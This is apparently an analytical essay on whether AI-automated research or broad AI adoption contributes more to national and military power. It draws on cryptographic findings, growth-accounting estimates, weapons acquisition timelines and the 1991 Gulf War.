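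Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as the least cable that will connect a group of towns. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought one like it for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. They checked, simplified and clarified what it produced, whereas for the earlier result Alpöge had supplied direction and left the checking to computers.

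The algorithm is dual use in principle, because telephone companies and army signals units both need cheap networks. But it will probably change little for either. Existing methods were already nearly as fast, and one from the 1990s matches its speed on average by making random choices.

### Cryptography

RSA is one of the oldest systems for encrypting messages and signing documents, and it is secure only as long as nobody can factor the very large numbers in its keys. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, produced two results that make the older 1024-bit keys easier to attack. One makes it easier to forge signatures, and the other makes it easier to factor keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Organisations have been warned for years to move to longer keys,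 but old equipment often stays in use long after such warnings.

Here the same result matters to both companies and intelligence services. A company that still uses short keys has to replace them, because a criminal who can forge its signature could pass off malicious software as an official update. An intelligence service could use the same weakness, with no further development for military use, to impersonate a supplier or read messages it intercepted and stored years ago.

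Who learns of a weakness first therefore matters a great deal. Defenders can change their keys if the discoverer publishes a warning, but a state that keeps its discovery secret can exploit the weakness until somebody else finds it.

*AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes an earlier case that shows how finding a flaw early can help defenders. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours and had little human help. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme before banks and governments had come to depend on it.

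Birch also mentions that cryptography was conspicuously absent from a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI. If companies publish less in the fields that matter most to governments, the public record will understate what AI can do there.

Events in early December fit that suspicion. On 2 December, the National Security Agency and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Stone's *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (2026). Stone also found no public evidence for rumours that a laboratory had broken the longer RSA keys. Three days later, according to Associated Press' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased models at each company had separately found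 weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. Both companies had reported the findings to the American government, treating mathematical results as a matter of national security.

### Proteins, weather and materials

Generous and colleagues compare AI's results in the physical sciences with earlier rates of progress. They imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 forecasting when three advances will arrive. The last column of the table shows reworked versions of their figures.

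| Field | Earlier rate | AI result | Los Alamos estimate without AI | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016 | Close to experimental accuracy | 2070s | 76% in 2070, 84% by the end of 2079 |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | 45,000 times as fast | 2045 | 23 years, so 2045 from a 2022 start |
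| Materials | About 2,500 new stable compounds a year | Nearly 400,000 | More than a century | 160 years |

The arithmetic is broadly correct, but the first two dates depend on choices that Generous and colleagues do not defend. Their protein forecast extends a straight line through two points. AlphaFold's median score on the hardest proteins in the 2020 competition was about 87 out of 100. The straight line would reach that score in about 2083, and growth by a constant percentage each year would reach it in about 2043, so AlphaFold was decades ahead of both forecasts.

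The weather date is counted from 2022, when the AI model FourCastNet appeared. A forecast made in 2010 would have given 2033. But Generous and colleagues point out that real simulations rarely get the full benefit of faster computers, so ordinary progress might have taken longer than 23 years.

All three advances have military as well as civilian uses. Protein structures help drug designers and are relevant to biological security. Generous and colleagues treat weather modelling as representative of the complex simulations that weapons designers rely on. They also list hypersonic missiles, tank armour and stealth among the uses of new materials.

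The weather comparison may not carry over well to weapons. FourCastNet learned from decades of global weather records, whereas the United States has carried out only about a thousand nuclear tests. Designers could train an AI model on the output of their existing simulations, and the model would run faster than those simulations but would also copy their errors. A simulation that runs 45,000 times as fast does not produce discoveries 45,000 times as fast, because somebody still has to choose what to simulate and test the result.

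The materials figure has a more serious weakness, because it counts compounds that Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicts would be stable. When DeepMind published the list in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, fewer than one in 500. A stable compound can also be useless or too expensive to make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The figure of 160 years therefore measures how much faster AI can list candidate compounds, not how much sooner anyone will have better armour or batteries.

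### Automated laboratories

Robots could shorten the wait between a prediction and a test. In the best-known trial, a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make compounds that computers had predicted. It chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, examined the products with X-rays and adjusted the recipe when an attempt failed. In 2023, its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

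A group of other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the supposed successes, it had probably made a known compound whose atoms were less ordered than the prediction required. The robots could evidently do the manual work. The weak point was the software that interpreted the results, which better AI could improve.

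Such a laboratory is also slow. At 58 targets in 17 days, it would need more than 300 years to try each of the 400,000 predicted materials once. A thousand laboratories would need about four months. The American government's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, includes plans for robotic laboratories, but a government has to buy each furnace and X-ray machine, whereas it can copy an AI model at almost no cost. Once a laboratory has made a compound, engineers still have to find out whether it conducts, cracks or corrodes, and some of those tests take years.

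### From digital research to experiments

Some of the progress in digital fields will carry over to other fields. Models that write code for Anthropic can also write control software for instruments, and models that find proofs can help physicists with theory. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which Generous and colleagues cite, has specialised agents that summarise papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments, with feedback from human scientists. If such tools help a laboratory waste fewer experiments, it will get more from the same equipment.

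AI's largest research successes so far have come in fields where earlier scientists left large archives of data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and FourCastNet learned from old weather records. Few fields have comparable archives. In military fields, the records may be small, secret or scattered among contractors, which helps explain why Los Alamos wants to train models on its own records.

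For the rest, the bottleneck formula suggests how much of the speedup is lost. At an elasticity of 0.7, ten times the thinking raises output 2.4-fold if thinking and experiments carry equal weight, but only about 1.5-fold if experiments carry three-quarters of the weight. These weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for metallurgy or drug development. METR's result does not provide those measurements, because it comes from tasks with clear answers in an industry that runs its experiments on chips.

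The thin evidence from physical science may partly reflect timing. A drug that an AI system designed in early 2026 could not have finished human trials by the end of the year, and testing how an alloy wears might take longer than that. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine American military superiority. Since then, the results closest to such a breakthrough have been in cryptography, where researchers can test an idea without building anything.

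## Whether research or ordinary work is AI's main source of advantage

Even a country whose AI does excellent research might gain more from AI that settles insurance claims, keeps accounts and drives lorries, because employers spend far more on that kind of work than on research. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI estimates that workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year in total, much of which would go to AI if it could do every job.

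The second premise therefore requires a reason why research should matter more than its small share of the wage bill suggests. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that there is one, at least for the economy. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they expect the same AI to add more by doing all other work.

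### How economists divide up growth

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. A bakery can raise it by buying a bigger oven, hiring bakers with more experience, or finding a better way to run the kitchen with the same staff and equipment. *Growth accounting* divides a whole economy's growth among similar sources. Statisticians estimate how much of the growth in labour productivity came from extra capital per hour worked and how much from a more skilled workforce. They subtract both, and the remainder is growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined.

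Because TFP is a remainder, it includes more than inventions. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technological change alongside efficiency improvements, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses. The table gives the Bureau's figures for American private business outside farming, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

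| Source of growth, 1987–2024 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Capital per hour worked | 0.9 |
| (of which research, treated as an asset) | 0.1 |
| Make-up of the workforce | 0.3 |
| TFP | 0.9 |
| (of which spillovers from private research) | 0.2 |
| Labour productivity | 2.0 |

Research appears twice because an invention benefits both the firm that paid for it and other firms that copy it or build on it. Economists call the benefit to those other firms a *spillover*.

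Erdil and Barnett use the Bureau's figures for 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year and TFP about 0.8%. The Bureau credits research funded by private firms with 0.2 points of that. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after largely unexpected changes in the research budgets of five American agencies. Erdil and Barnett take from it the estimate that publicly funded research accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Research as a whole then contributes 0.4 points, about a fifth of labour productivity growth, while extra capital contributes about half.

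The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, and by Erdil and Barnett's count capital also contributes about five times as much to growth. Labour matters even more. Economists estimate that 10% more labour would raise American output by about 6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably five times the effect of 10% more research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating whatever the economy now pays most for would produce the most economic value.

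### What the accounts leave out

The 0.2-point figure for private research covers only spillovers. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the Bureau explains that the total effect also includes the direct returns to the firms doing the research. Adding those returns, which are 0.1 points in the table, raises research's share of growth from about a fifth to about a quarter.

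The spillover figure also depends on an assumed rate of return. The Bureau's method note, *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018), assumes that private research returns 30% a year and public research 10%. On those assumptions, public research added only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 2016, a quarter of the amount that Erdil and Barnett use. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on nondefence public research at 140 to 210%, so economists evidently disagree widely about the size of these spillovers.

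A larger correction is needed for capital, because much of the growth that growth accounting credits to capital comes from investment that happens only because TFP is rising. If technology stopped improving, firms would soon run out of profitable uses for more of the same machines. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that, in standard growth theory, income per person would then stop rising. In the textbook version of the theory, using Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of output to labour of 0.6, each point of TFP growth eventually produces 1/0.6, or about 1.7, points of growth in output per worker. The 0.4 points from research become about 0.67, or 35% of the total. If research were responsible for all TFP growth, its share would be about 70%.

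Jones and Summers use this reasoning to estimate what research is worth. They divide the lasting gain from a year of research by its cost:

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / s

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, about 1.8% in the United States, r is the discount rate, which converts future gains into today's money, and s is the share of national income spent on research, about 2.7%. With a discount rate of 5%, a dollar spent on research returns about $13. This estimate assumes that formal research causes all the growth. Allowing for slow adoption and for learning on the job lowers the return, while counting better health and the benefits to other countries raises it. They find that the return stays high under any plausible adjustments.

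If the true return is close to that high, the five-to-one spending ratio is a poor measure of what research is worth to a country. Firms spend according to the profits they expect to keep, and Erdil and Barnett themselves stress that most of the gains from research go to others. That is a good reason to expect AI companies to earn most of their revenue from ordinary work. But a government also cares about gains to other firms, as long as those gains stay in the country. The gains may not stay for long, because any number of people can use an idea at once. Charles Jones (2021) makes this point in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* and notes that essentially every country eventually benefits from ideas created elsewhere.

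Erdil and Barnett anticipated the objection that they undercount research. They reply that research is unlikely to explain most of the variation in total factor productivity (TFP) between places and periods, because TFP also depends on many other factors, including management and the spread of existing methods. Countries with access to the same textbooks do differ enormously in productivity. But those differences mostly reflect how far a country lags behind the best available technology, and are weaker evidence of what advances that technology.

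### When research effort can be multiplied

The share of past growth that came from research reflects how many researchers there were. Charles Jones attributes more than 80% of American growth since 1950 to rising education, better use of talent and a growing share of people doing research. None of these trends can continue indefinitely, but he suggests that AI could change this by replacing people as researchers. A government deciding where to assign AI workers needs to know how much each additional one would add in research and in ordinary work.

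Erdil and Barnett's figures imply that 10% more research eventually raises output by about 1.2%. They also give a higher estimate of about 3%, based on work by Bloom and colleagues. The values in MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth equation also imply about 3% (an elasticity of 0.75 ÷ 2.4 = 0.31), and *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) gives an elasticity of 0.38, or just under 4%.

Suppose a country has 20 million ordinary workers and 1 million researchers, all on the same pay, and acquires 10,000 AI workers as capable as its people. If the AI workers do ordinary jobs, they increase that workforce by 0.05% and output by 0.03%. If they do research, they increase research effort by 1%, and output eventually rises by 0.12% on the low estimate or 0.3% on the high one. By Erdil and Barnett's numbers, the first AI workers would therefore raise output four to ten times as much in research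 as in ordinary jobs. The advantage would be somewhat smaller if part of research's effect on output comes from laboratory equipment.

The advantage of research over ordinary work shrinks as the number of researchers grows. In this example, the country should send AI workers to research until it has about 4 million researchers on the low estimate, or 10 million on the high one. After that, it should put most new AI workers into ordinary jobs. Quadrupling output through ordinary work alone would take about 180 million AI workers. Doing it through research alone would take about 100 million on the high estimate and 100 billion on the low one.

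This arithmetic supports Erdil and Barnett's conclusion that most AI will end up doing ordinary work, but it also gives a government with few AI workers a good reason to start with research. It leaves out bottlenecks and treats a gain that may take a decade as equal to an immediate one. Fieldhouse and Mertens found clear effects of public research on productivity only after 8 to 15 years. The estimates also come from a period when research effort grew by a few percent a year, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the return to research outside such steady growth still needs to be measured.

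### Whether research would be automated last

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They took a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone, among them writing papers, applying for grants and advising doctors. Those six include only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and production methods. They don't include the most important task, which is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. When Erdil and Barnett had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, it also classed many of them as needing a physical presence or complex computer use. They conclude that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will already be able to do most other people's jobs.

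That conclusion is about full automation, but a laboratory could gain a lot before then. An AI system could plan the study while a technician handles the toxic materials. In Benjamin Jones's task model, research could go up to about seven times as fast if machines took over 6 of 14 equally weighted human tasks and also became infinitely productive at everything they already do. Some of the remaining eight tasks don't require physical work either. Erdil and Barnett put "plan and direct studies" among the eight because it requires managing a long project, working with other people and using software, but developers can improve these abilities without building a robot.

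AI research, which needs no physical laboratory, is a likely exception to their order of automation. AI companies know the work well and have years of their own code and experimental results to train on. They pay their researchers so much that even an expensive AI system could be worth running, and no regulator requires a licensed person to sign off on each experiment. Unlike a surgeon or an air traffic controller, a researcher can also be wrong most of the time and still be valuable, as long as experiments rule out the bad ideas.

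### The record since 2025

Several of Erdil and Barnett's claims now look weaker, at least for AI research. They observed that programming tools had automated much of the coding in research without dramatically accelerating it, but METR has since measured such an acceleration at Anthropic. They also expected future progress to come mainly from more computing power. METR did not think faster growth in computing power caused the acceleration, though computing power may still drive much of the underlying progress.

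They also predicted that AI's effects would be "diffuse and salient", spread across the economy and obvious to everyone before research accelerated. The acceleration at Anthropic, however, was concentrated in one company, and outsiders saw only part of it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The academics in the group were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

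Other evidence since 2025 supports Erdil and Barnett's view. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers had to speed up far more than progress did, as expected if thinking is only one of several scarce inputs. The claim that AI would automate most other jobs before a medical scientist's is still untested, because no AI system has taken over that job.

Productivity data do not yet support either side. American labour productivity grew 2.2% in 2025, slightly above its long-run average, and TFP grew 0.8%, slightly below. Those figures predate most of the acceleration that METR measured, and the Bureau treats them as preliminary. They are also consistent with a wide range of forecasts. A review cited by Haskel and Corrado reports that economists expect AI to add 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from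 AI should we expect, how soon?* forecasts 3 to 9 percentage points of extra economic growth a year in the near future, probably towards the lower end, as people start managing teams of AI agents.

Coding agents make it harder to separate research from ordinary work. Writing software is ordinary work at a bank and part of research at an AI company, and the same model does both. A company that trains a model to sell to banks may also use it for its own research.

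### Economic growth and strategic power

The comparison so far has used economic output, which can diverge sharply from a state's ability to deter a rival. An intelligence agency's discovery of how to read another country's military messages might decide a war, but it has no market price. The Bureau's accounts cover private business and exclude general government, so a navy that becomes twice as good at finding submarines adds nothing to them.

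American history gives some idea of the size of this gap. Between the Second World War and 2021, the government's stock of defence research averaged 2.7% of national income, compared with 3.9% for other public research. That defence research helped produce the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry American nuclear weapons. Yet Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that increases in defence research led to lasting gains in business productivity within 15 years. They suggest that secrecy limits spillovers and that defence money goes more to development than to basic science. Their defence estimates are imprecise, and they cite a 2025 study by Enrico Moretti and colleagues that found productivity gains from defence research across a group of rich countries. Even so, growth accounting would be a poor way to judge what that research did for American power.

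A state could therefore accept Erdil and Barnett's numbers and still assign its first AI researchers to chips, cyber operations and weapons. Better chips would let it run more AI, and a new method of breaking into networks could give it an advantage within weeks. Making restaurants 10% more productive would do more for living standards but hardly anything for the state's security.

A state can separate economic power from military power only to a limited extent. If output grows 10% and the state spends 3% of the original total on its armed forces, putting the whole gain into defence would more than quadruple the military budget. Few governments could do that in peacetime, but many have done something similar in a long war. Weapons research also depends on ordinary industry for its equipment, test sites and power. Erdil and Barnett expect that, even once AI can do all research, it will speed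 up science mainly by building the infrastructure that experiments need. A country that automated its laboratories but not their suppliers would soon run short of equipment for its experiments.

The strategic case for research is therefore strongest where a discovery can be used without much industrial production, as in codebreaking and cyber operations. For ships, aircraft and ammunition, broad automation of ordinary work could matter at least as much as research.

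### Ding's case for wide adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a conclusion close to Erdil and Barnett's from the history of rising powers. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and combine well with other advances. Ding thinks a country's rise depended on how widely it used the new technology, whoever invented it. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating the most innovative new industries. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the book with Ding in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

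In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, along with the use of basic chemical processes in many industries. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics, and the usual theory predicted that it would overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to American businesses adopting computers more widely. In each case, he thinks the successful country trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Britain had done this during the first Industrial Revolution with evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and the United States later did it with computer science degrees.

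David Kang, one of the reviewers, doubts that the Japanese case shows much about technology, because a country with a much smaller population was never likely to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan came close enough to pose a real challenge, since its economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is easier to apply in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding accepts that forecasts are imperfect but points to early signs, such as the number of fields whose patents mention a technology.

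Ding's theory also involves long delays. Inference Magazine notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920. Steam engines added only 0.2% a year to productivity for two decades, then 0.38% a year for the next two. If AI spreads at that speed, a lead in research could decide a conflict long before wide adoption had much effect. AI may spread faster, because software doesn't require rewiring every factory and AI can help install itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly suggest that AI may be unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread.

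Ding explains economic leadership, which took decades to turn into military strength. But research can give a country a military advantage without making it the economic leader. Germany's chemical industry did not make Germany the most productive economy, but its process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air let the country keep producing explosives in the First World War after Britain's blockade cut off nitrate imports from Chile. That advantage would not have shown up in productivity figures. Germany still lost to a coalition with far greater industrial output.

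His argument is also compatible with a version of the second premise. Research laboratories use AI too, so adoption could matter partly because it produces research. A country where thousands of ordinary laboratories use AI well could have more research capacity than one with a single brilliant AI company.

### What each view predicts

The two positions lead to different expectations about the next few years.

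| | If research matters most | If wide use matters most |
|---|---|---|
| What changes first | Military or intelligence capabilities, with little change in national productivity | Jobs and productivity across many industries |
| What companies do with their best models | Keep them for their own researchers, or for the state | Sell them to as many customers as possible |
| A country with superb laboratories but slow adoption | Gains power | Falls behind, as Germany and Japan did |
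| A rival that steals a frontier model | Gains a great deal at once | Gains little unless it has enough engineers to put the model to use |

Erdil and Barnett differ from Ding about timing. They think broad automation could eventually make economic growth ten times as fast as today, whereas Ding's cases unfolded over decades. All three would expect visible change in ordinary workplaces before any large shift in power.

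The United States is a poor test because it may lead in both research and adoption. It has several of the strongest AI companies, and Ding judges it better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. A country that used foreign models in every office and factory but did little advanced research of its own would be a better test. If its armed forces gained on the leaders', that would be evidence that wide adoption matters more. If it grew rich while rivals read its messages and tracked its submarines, research would have been the greater source of power.

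## From a discovery to a weapon in service

If a navy discovered a better way to find submarines, engineers would still have to design a detector that uses it. The navy would then have to test the detector, produce it and train people to operate it, and commanders would need a new doctrine, meaning an agreed way of fighting with it. If all this takes ten years or more, a country can lead the world in automated research for a long time before that lead makes its armed forces any stronger.

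### The steps after a discovery

AI helps most with design. Generous and colleagues report that NASA has begun to use AI to help design complex engineered systems, and that the major chip companies now use it to lay out their chips. Faster simulations also let engineers compare many more versions of a design before they build one.

Testing speeds up less. Simulations can rule out bad designs early, so fewer prototypes have to be built, but a navy still has to test its new detector at sea, in different waters and seasons, against submarines whose crews are trying hard to hide.

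Production depends on factories, suppliers and skilled workers, and delays on one project can hold up the next. In May 2026, the US Navy's future aircraft carrier Doris Miller was delayed until 2034. Ceder (2026) reported in *Future aircraft carrier Doris Miller delayed until 2034* that a navy official attributed this to construction delays on the Enterprise, another carrier of the same class. Faster research would have done little to prevent those construction delays.

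GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in July 2026 that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that the average had risen over the past year. As an illustration, a 12-year programme might consist of three years of design, three of testing, four of production, and two of training and doctrine. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall to 9.3 years. If AI also halved the time for testing, it would fall to 7.8. Even instant design and testing would leave six years. Real stages overlap, but the slow ones would soon account for most of the wait, much as experiments do in research.

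The Pentagon has tried to save time by making more use of rapid acquisition routes, which are supposed to take no more than five years. GAO found that some programmes entered these routes with technologies that needed longer to develop. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) cites the army's augmented-reality headgear for close combat, which has yet to deliver. Automated research could shorten this kind of delay, because the engineers are still solving technical problems.

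Production times can change too. Work on the first of the navy's new Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and then fell behind schedule. By November 2026, work rates had more than doubled and the boat was back on track for delivery in 2028, according to *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026). Small weapons can reach the front much sooner than submarines. Pruet and colleagues point to the war in Ukraine, where unmanned systems and digital operations have undermined old assumptions about how well large weapons survive. Codebreaking and cyberattacks require no factory production.

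### How armed forces take up new technology

Even a working weapon built in large numbers is of little use to a force that has not learned to fight with it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and much less on the technology. He compared the problem to putting a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it, which only direct experience would give them.

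Electricity provides a long historical record of how a discovery enters military use. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) traced its military uses from the 1870s onwards and compared them with the submarine, a much narrower invention from the same period. The table lists some of the dates they give.

| Technology | First introduced | In wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | Early 1870s | Half the battle fleet had centrally directed firing by 1914 |
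| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, in Germany |
| Submarines, leading navies | 1900 | 1913 |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a full part of its operations. Many senior officers disliked it because it let people on land give orders to captains, who had always been their own masters at sea. Bradley Fiske, who did more than almost anyone to bring electricity into the American navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Other writers at the time expected electric rays that would kill whole armies. Electricity mattered mostly for communications, and later for radar.

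Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies take much longer than narrow ones to change armed forces. Their dates only partly support this. Radio took about as long to spread through the leading navies as submarines did. The longer delays came from the need to redesign equipment for aircraft and armies, and from the decades between the first electrical machines and the first useful military devices.

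The distinction matters for automated research because AI can strengthen armed forces in two ways. Officers can use it for planning, logistics and intelligence, which would require changes throughout the organisation, as electricity did. AI can also invent a better detector or missile, which the armed forces then adopt like any other new weapon. The second case is closer to the submarine, which still took about 13 years.

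War can greatly shorten these delays. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity in factories for much of this kind of growth. They also describe how Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but then failed to keep up with Britain because its electrical industry was too weak.

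### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the defeat of Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its soldiers had plenty of time to dig in. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

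How many years of military lead a head start in AI gives depends on how fast AI-automated research moves. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, a little more than ten times the old pace. At exactly ten times, a leader with a two-year head start makes 20 years of progress while its rival makes two, putting it 18 years ahead. A one-year head start gives a lead of nine years, well short of the one he describes for 1991, and a three-year head start gives 27.

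These gaps are in designs, whereas the coalition's lead in 1991 was in weapons its soldiers already had. The American army, for example, received its first M1 tanks in 1980 and had a decade to learn how to use them.

If both countries took 12 years to bring a design into service, the 18-year gap would appear on the battlefield only after 12 years. In the meantime, the rival could steal the designs, prepare countermeasures or build something else. A rival that could bring its weapons into service two years sooner than the leader would cancel the whole advantage, because two years of research at the new pace are worth 20 at the old one. At that pace, a country could lose more from slow shipyards than from starting its AI programme late.

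Aschenbrenner partly anticipates this. The robot factories he expects would shorten production, but they are a second large assumption on top of the one about research. He also thinks superhuman hacking might disable a rival's forces before the leader had built any new weapons. His suggestion that a lead of only months could be decisive relies partly on such hacking, about which the Gulf War offers little evidence.

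### Why the coalition lost so few people

Historians and military analysts disagree about what explains the result of the Gulf War. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, describes a group of theorists who accept that technology was important but credit the result mainly to the better training, skill and dedication of the American forces. The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks neither technology nor skill can explain it alone.

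*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) corrects parts of the usual story. The coalition had 795,000 troops and clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the region as a whole, whereas Aschenbrenner says it barely matched them. The ground war also followed six weeks of bombing that destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks. But roughly 2,000 tanks survived, and the crews of at least 600 of them, mostly in the elite Republican Guard, fought back. The Iraqis were not outnumbered locally in several of the main battles, yet they did almost no damage.

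Better tanks do not fully explain the coalition's low losses in 1991. Two divisions of US Marines fought mainly in tanks designed in the 1960s, without the new sights or armour, and lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in California, units with the newest tanks regularly fought mock battles against American soldiers playing an enemy with Soviet-style tanks, and almost always lost. Skill does not fully explain the low losses either. The Israelis were far better soldiers than their opponents in 1967, but their loss rate was more than ten times as high as the coalition's in 1991.

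Biddle argues that the new weapons made mistakes much more dangerous, and that the Iraqis made many. At the battle of 73 Easting, Republican Guard crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were outside their tanks when the attack began.

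Analysts from the US Army and a defence research institute built a detailed computer model of this battle and reran it with changes. The table shows the predicted losses of American vehicles.

| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, badly dug in | As in 1991 | 2 |
| No warning only | As in 1991 | 5 |
| Badly dug in only | As in 1991 | About 2 |
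| Neither | As in 1991 | Almost 50 |
| No warning, badly dug in | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Badly dug in only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| No warning, badly dug in | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |

Despite their technology, the Americans would have lost more than 70% of their vehicles if the Iraqis had avoided two basic mistakes. American mistakes mattered too. When the attacking American formation straggled in the model, its losses rose from 2 to more than 25, even though the Iraqis still made both of their mistakes.

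These results weaken the argument that a technological lead brings an easy victory over a competent opponent. But they also give Aschenbrenner some support, since either mistake alone was enough to ruin the Iraqis, and few armies could count on making no mistakes. A model of one desert battle is also weak evidence about a technological gap of 50 or 100 years, or about weapons that AI systems operate. If the software that guides a drone also decides how to use it, a country could gain skill and technology together, and Biddle's distinction between the two would matter less.

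Biddle also notes that experts greatly overestimated coalition casualties. The best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten. These experts were judging weapons that already existed, while a government estimating what its lead in AI research would be worth in a war has much less evidence.

### Submarines that will serve until the 2080s

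Generous and colleagues write that defence planning depends on a country's weapons development staying in step with the new options that science gives its rivals. A planner who orders a submarine to serve for 40 years has to guess what detectors it will face at the end of that time. That guess could be badly wrong if AI speeds up science but not shipbuilding.

The submarine scenario from Pruet and colleagues shows how large the mismatch could become. They suppose that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced by a century, to the level planners had expected for 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment. Undersea sensing would already be about 50 years ahead of the level expected when that submarine retires, which implies a retirement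 date of around 2080.

The trouble would start well before 2040. If the submarines have to stay hidden from the detectors that planners expect in 2080, the year in which science reaches that level is

2030 + 50 / m

where m is how many times faster than usual the field advances. At ten times the usual pace, the year is 2035, only seven years after the navy hopes to receive the first boat. At three times it is about 2047, and at twice the usual pace it is 2055. Even a modest acceleration would therefore use up much of the safety margin that planners thought they had.

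The scenario is about science, however, and someone would still have to manufacture the detectors, spread them over a vast area of ocean and keep them working. Physics also limits what better instruments can do. The magnetic disturbance from a hull fades with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector has to be about 1,000 times as sensitive to work from ten times as far away. Nobody knows whether a century of ordinary progress would make the oceans transparent, so ten years of very fast progress might not.

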